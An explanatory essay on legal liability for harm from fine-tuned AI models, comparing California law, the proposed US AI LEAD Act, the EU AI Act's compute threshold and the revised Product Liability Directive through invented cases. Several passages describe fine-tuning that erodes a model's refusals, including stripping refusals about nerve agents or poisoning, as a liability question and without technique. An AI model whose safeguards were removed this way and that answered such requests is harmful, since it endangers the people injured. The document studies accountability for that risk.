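Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), an announcement from the office of Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind the law, describes it as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

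The three verbs cover the whole chain, since a developer builds the model, a customer modifies it by tuning, and either may use it. But the law doesn't set how they split the damages. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that others were at fault. In the father's case, the health company could not blame the model, but it and the developer could blame each other.

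That contest matters most when one of them is bankrupt. Suppose the father wins $2 million, made up of $1.2 million for medical costs and lost earnings and $800,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the health company, which can pay nothing, and 30% to the developer. How much he receives depends on whether the law makes each defendant cover the other's share, a rule called joint liability.

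| Rule | Developer pays | Father goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share (Florida) | $600,000 | $1.4 million |
| Joint for financial losses only (California, in negligence cases) | $1.44 million | $560,000 |
| Joint for everything | $2 million | Nothing |

A second California law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted in 2025, it requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and it lets people injured by a breach sue the operator. The operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to the public, which will usually be the customer rather than the model's developer. The law excludes ordinary customer-service bots and probably doesn't cover a health advice line either.

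The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would divide liability more fully. BillTrack50 listed it as still in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Under the bill, a developer pays for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system for itself or others, is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A deployer that did neither can have the case against it dismissed if the developer is in court and able to pay.

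The bill does not fit fine-tuning well. It counts a deployer's change as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The health company might therefore escape liability for its transcripts, because it uploaded them to a tuning service that the developer itself sells. But the bill also defines a developer as anyone who "designs" an AI system, and it lists choosing training data and fine-tuning as parts of design. On that reading the health company is a developer too and owes the same care. Congress would need to settle this before passing the bill, because the father's claim would be against different companies under the two readings.

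The bill would also make some contract terms unenforceable. A developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm that the product causes. The same would apply to terms that end users accept, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary confirms. These limits would threaten the caps on what a customer can recover from its developer. It is less clear whether they would apply to the customer's promise to cover the developer's losses, since the bill doesn't mention such promises.

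Under the bill, a deployer can be made to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but there is no matching rule for an insolvent deployer. Where both are at fault, each is liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Although the bill also uses the words "jointly and severally", this seems to leave the father in the first row of the table.

The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about due process and fairness, because a company would face a standard that didn't exist when it acted. States could still adopt stronger protections.

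### The case for making both companies pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With a tuned model, that is often the developer for some failures and the customer for others. The developer can measure how tuning affects refusals across thousands of customers, improve the training method once and run a classifier on every conversation. The health company can ask the patient's age, employ a pharmacist and notice when the same person keeps asking about undetectable drugs. If only the customer is liable, the developer has less reason to take its own precautions.

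A second argument is that a firm which can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the health company has $100,000 and runs a one-in-ten risk each year of a $2 million judgment. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10,000. It has no financial reason to spend $30,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk. If the developer had to pay the remaining $1.9 million, its expected loss would be $190,000, and it would insist on the precaution before approving the company.

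The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page case for the AI LEAD Act makes the same argument, that companies will build safer systems if they are held responsible for their choices. The argument is strong where the developer can see the risk and act on it, but it doesn't show that a developer should pay for every mistake in every customer's product.

### What could go wrong

Developers might respond by withdrawing the service, which has a precedent in medicine. The chemical company DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small firm that made jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases because courts applied the component-part doctrine, but it still had to defend them, and it stopped selling its materials for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to protect such suppliers, fearing that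 patients would lose devices they needed. A model developer could similarly refuse small medical firms while still serving large hospitals that can pay their own judgments. Some refusals would be sensible, but others would deprive a rural clinic of a useful tool.

Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell raised a broader objection in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that, for widely sold products, market pressure and regulation may already make firms careful, so liability adds little safety while legal costs raise prices. This is less convincing for tuned models. Buyers avoid an unsafe car once its faults become known, but users of the health service don't know which model it runs on, whether the company tuned it, or how often it refuses requests.

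Shared liability could also lead both companies to pay for the same precaution. Some precautions cost little to duplicate. A pharmacist who spends three minutes on each of 1,000 test answers needs 50 hours, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. Reviewing every piece of individual advice takes 500 hours and costs $50,000 a day, which is too expensive to do twice. The companies can agree by contract who does the expensive work, provided that the developer checks that it gets done.

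The hardest objection to making developers pay concerns misuse they could not have foreseen. A developer with thousands of customers cannot anticipate everything their users will do with a model, and a rule that made it pay for all the resulting harm would turn it into an insurer of other people's crimes. Negligence law already limits liability to foreseeable harm, and the AI LEAD Act's rule on dangerous defects covers only reasonably foreseeable misuse. This limit protects developers less than it seems to, because almost any harm is foreseeable in general terms. Every developer knows, for example, that some people poison their spouses. Courts would have to ask something narrower, such as whether the developer knew that this tuned model had become more willing to help poisoners, and whether an inexpensive check would have revealed it.

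## How does EU law divide responsibility when a customer modifies a model?

If the invented health company opened its website to patients in Lithuania, it would come under two European laws. The AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone gets hurt, and public authorities enforce them. The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. A customer that does too little fine-tuning to trigger the AI Act's rule on modified models can still owe compensation under the directive.

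### Who is a "provider"?

In the term "provider-side classifier", the provider is whoever runs the model. The AI Act gives "provider" a legal meaning that can also cover a customer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

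The Act also separates models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. The model developer is therefore the provider of the general-purpose model, and the health company is the provider of the advice service it built on that model. A hospital that bought the service for its own patients would be a deployer, but the father who asks about fever medicine is neither a provider nor a deployer.

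If the health company fine-tunes the model, it may also be the provider of the tuned model. It would then take on duties that otherwise belong to the developer.

### The one-third threshold

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) doesn't specify how much a company must change a model to become its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is a danger that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU.

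The Commission uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as an indication of whether a change is significant. A company normally becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the health company tuned it with 10²¹, or 0.002% of the original compute. The company does not become the model's provider, because the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 17,000 times the amount used for tuning.

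By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. For a model with a trillion weights, 10²¹ operations would cover about 170 million tokens, or roughly 110,000 transcripts of 1,500 tokens each. Reaching the threshold would take almost two billion such transcripts, which the company would need about 50 years to collect at 100,000 conversations a day.

Customers often don't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations, and the health company's tuning used 0.03% of that.

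### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission wanted most companies to be able to adapt models without taking on a model provider's duties, and its *General FAQ* gives innovation as the main reason. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, most of the documentation they owe covers only what they changed and the data they added. However, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission and meet the extra safety duties.

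According to the guidelines, the threshold is a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same training file takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore cover companies that tune large models but miss equally deep changes to small ones. The Commission also reasons that a modification above the threshold uses a lot of new data, which justifies the copyright duties, and that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how it will change the systemic risk.

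Compute is also fairly easy to measure before training starts. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that a related compute test, used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, is fairly straightforward for companies to apply.

The main criticism is that compute measures the effort put into a modification, not the loss of safety it causes. Even a short training run on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so the Commission's point about foreseeability also applies to small modifications.

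Lowering the threshold to 0.002% would make almost anyone who tunes a model a provider, including a firm that tunes one to sort invoices. The authorities still wouldn't know which models had stopped refusing harmful requests.

The Commission has room to act on a small but dangerous change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is only an indicative criterion, so other evidence could show that a change was significant. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, an earlier draft of the guidelines focused directly on whether a modification significantly changed a model's systemic risk. A customer that used 10²¹ operations to strip out a frontier model's refusals about nerve agents might still count as the modified model's provider. The FAQ, however, describes the exceptional circumstances only in terms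 of compute, so customers will probably treat the one-third figure as the rule. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ binds the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

### Who answers for lost refusals?

If a customer's modification falls below the threshold, the original developer is still the model's provider. The developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The Commission's FAQ lists what this information includes, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policies and the origin of its training data. The list doesn't include how often the model refuses harmful requests or how fine-tuning changes that.

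Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attack, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class, including the model in the example. Under the guidelines, these duties last for the model's whole life and cover any later development by the developer or on its behalf. Different rules apply to changes by another company.

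It is unclear which of these describes fine-tuning on the developer's own service. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer of a hosted service never receives the weights, which is a good argument for holding the developer responsible for the customer's tuned copy.

Even if that argument succeeds, the developer's extra duties cover only systemic risks. A model that no longer refuses questions about nerve agents could pose such a risk. A model that gives a father the adult dose, or tells a husband which heart drug is hard to detect, probably doesn't, because those harms don't depend on the abilities of the most advanced models.

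The customer is responsible for these everyday harms as provider of the finished service, and its duties depend on whether the service is "high-risk". That class covers a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education, and AI in products that already need a safety check by an outside body, including many medical devices. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient would probably qualify as high-risk.

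Much depends on the service's intended purpose, which the Act defines partly by the company's instructions and promotional material. A website that advertised "the right dose for your child" would be hard to classify as general information, even with a disclaimer.

A high-risk provider must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. These duties would cover the nurses' transcripts, including any bad advice in them. If the company later tuned the model again in a way that its original assessment didn't foresee, and the change affected compliance, it would need a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, lists fine-tuning and changes to safety filters among the modifications that could require a new assessment. The amount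 of compute used is irrelevant at this level.

The company would also have a right to the developer's help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The health company could use this rule to ask for refusal rates by subject, which OpenAI and Microsoft don't currently give their fine-tuning customers. Failure to comply can lead to fines.

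A developer might try to avoid this work by prohibiting high-risk uses. Under the Act, such a ban exempts a company whose finished AI system somebody else turns into a high-risk one, but CERRE notes that the rule on suppliers has no matching exception. So it is unclear whether Google, which bans clinical use in its Gemini API terms, would have to help a customer that ignored the ban.

Information flows less reliably from a company that modifies a system back to the original provider. CERRE finds that the company has no direct duty to inform the provider, and doubts that developers serving many customers through an API could monitor every use. Supervision is also split between the Commission, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which normally oversee the systems other companies build on them. After an accident, Lithuanian officials would examine the health company,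 while the Commission would examine the developer.

### What applies now

Most of the duties that would protect the health company's patients don't apply yet. The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Applies from | Duty | Who has it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful practices, and measures to build staff's knowledge of AI (eased in July 2026) | Both companies |
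| 2 August 2025 | Model documentation, copyright policy and systemic-risk duties | Developer |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are talking to an AI | Health company |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Either company, for a system it offers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | Health company, if its service falls under a listed use |
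| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | Health company, if its service is such a product |

The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A chatbot called "Nurse Amy" must already tell Lithuanian patients that it is an AI, even if the developer's terms don't require it. Existing medical device law also applies if the service counts as a device.

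A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is normally exempt until its design changes significantly. The health company could therefore launch in 2027 and avoid the 2028 rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tuning the model again might end the exemption, which would discourage the company from retuning it, even to correct it.

The ban that took effect on 2 December addresses the loss of refusals more directly. A company may not offer a system if the forbidden material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The amendment lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, alongside filters and usage restrictions. A customer whose fine-tuning removed an image model's refusals would need other effective safeguards, however little compute it had used. The ban doesn't cover wrong doses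 or advice on poisons.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. As with product liability in the United States, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive will cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), because a correction changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also gives the corrected date.

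A service launched before the new directive applies stays under the old law, but a substantial modification can bring it under the directive, which treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market. DataGuidance notes that this includes changes made through software updates or an AI system's continued learning. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Tuning that cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 80% could meet that test even if it used only 0.002% of the original compute.

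The directive covers death and personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor would recognise as an illness. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. The old minimum for property claims no longer applies. People can't claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy alone. The AI Dungeon players whose stories leaked onto a message board would have had to rely on data protection law instead.

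### The father's claim in Europe

The health company is the obvious defendant because it made the finished service. It could again argue that a wrong number is information, which the directive doesn't count as a product either. The father's complaint about the missing age check is stronger than it would be in an American court because the directive expressly includes software, but he must still persuade a judge that the design was defective.

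The model developer can be liable as the maker of a component. The father would have to show that the model itself was defective and made the service defective. The developer could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of the service or from the health company's instructions. That defence would probably succeed if the defect were a missing age check.

The developer's position is weaker where the complaint is that tuning removed the model's refusals. A maker remains responsible for modifications within its control, which under the directive include changes it authorises. A developer that sells a tuning service has plainly authorised tuning. It might still blame the transcripts, but it would have to explain why its own process let a harmless file damage a safety feature. It also could not easily argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, because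 the effect is well documented.

If a court found both companies jointly liable for €2 million and the health company was bankrupt, the developer would owe the father the full amount. The developer could then try to recover a share from the health company, probably with little success. If the developer's component defence succeeded, however, the father would have a claim only against the bankrupt health company.

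Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the father, so a clause in the website's terms would not reduce his compensation. This bar protects only injured people, so the customer's promise to cover the developer's losses can still decide which company finally pays. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* describes a rule that lets a very small maker of a software component agree with the final manufacturer that it won't have to reimburse the manufacturer. OpenAI and Google are far too large to benefit, but a small firm that tunes models for others might.

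The poisoned wife's family could sue as well, since the directive protects anyone a defective product injures, not only its buyers. The husband's crime wouldn't reduce what a liable company owes, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't lower the company's liability. Showing a defect would be harder. Courts judge safety by reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as a tired worker's mistake with a machine. Deliberate poisoning is very different, so the family would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a health chatbot to refuse a request like the husband's.

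### What an injured user still has to prove

Critics who doubt that the directive is useful for AI can point out that a patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The patient has at most a saved conversation as evidence, while the companies hold the training file, the test results and the refusal rates.

The directive reduces this imbalance. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and Reed Smith notes that it can require the evidence to be presented in an understandable form. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these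 presumptions.

A further presumption applies when a product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties could eventually help a patient prove his claim. Those duties won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so the delay also weakens claims for compensation.

If nobody kept a tuned model's safety scores, a court that ordered Microsoft to disclose them might learn only that the model had passed. The father could manage without the scores, since the wrong dose in the saved conversation is strong evidence by itself. The wife's family would need them more, because one bad answer doesn't show whether the tuning made the model less safe than the original.

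### How far the member states have got

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for passing them is 9 December 2026. By Reed Smith's count in August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Several governments planned to bring bills to parliament in the autumn, so more countries have probably finished since.

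The national laws will differ, even though the directive is meant to prevent stricter or looser rules in most respects. Payment for pain and suffering depends on each country's law. Finland will not let makers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will in most cases. Finland and Sweden have also drafted an easier test for when a case is complex enough to presume a defect, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

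Delay in passing national laws matters to patients because a person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. A Lithuanian father whose child was injured by a chatbot launched in January 2027 could use the new rules. If Spain had still not passed its law, a Spanish father with the same complaint would have to sue under the old law. The Spanish court would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed, but the father might first have to argue that the software was a product.
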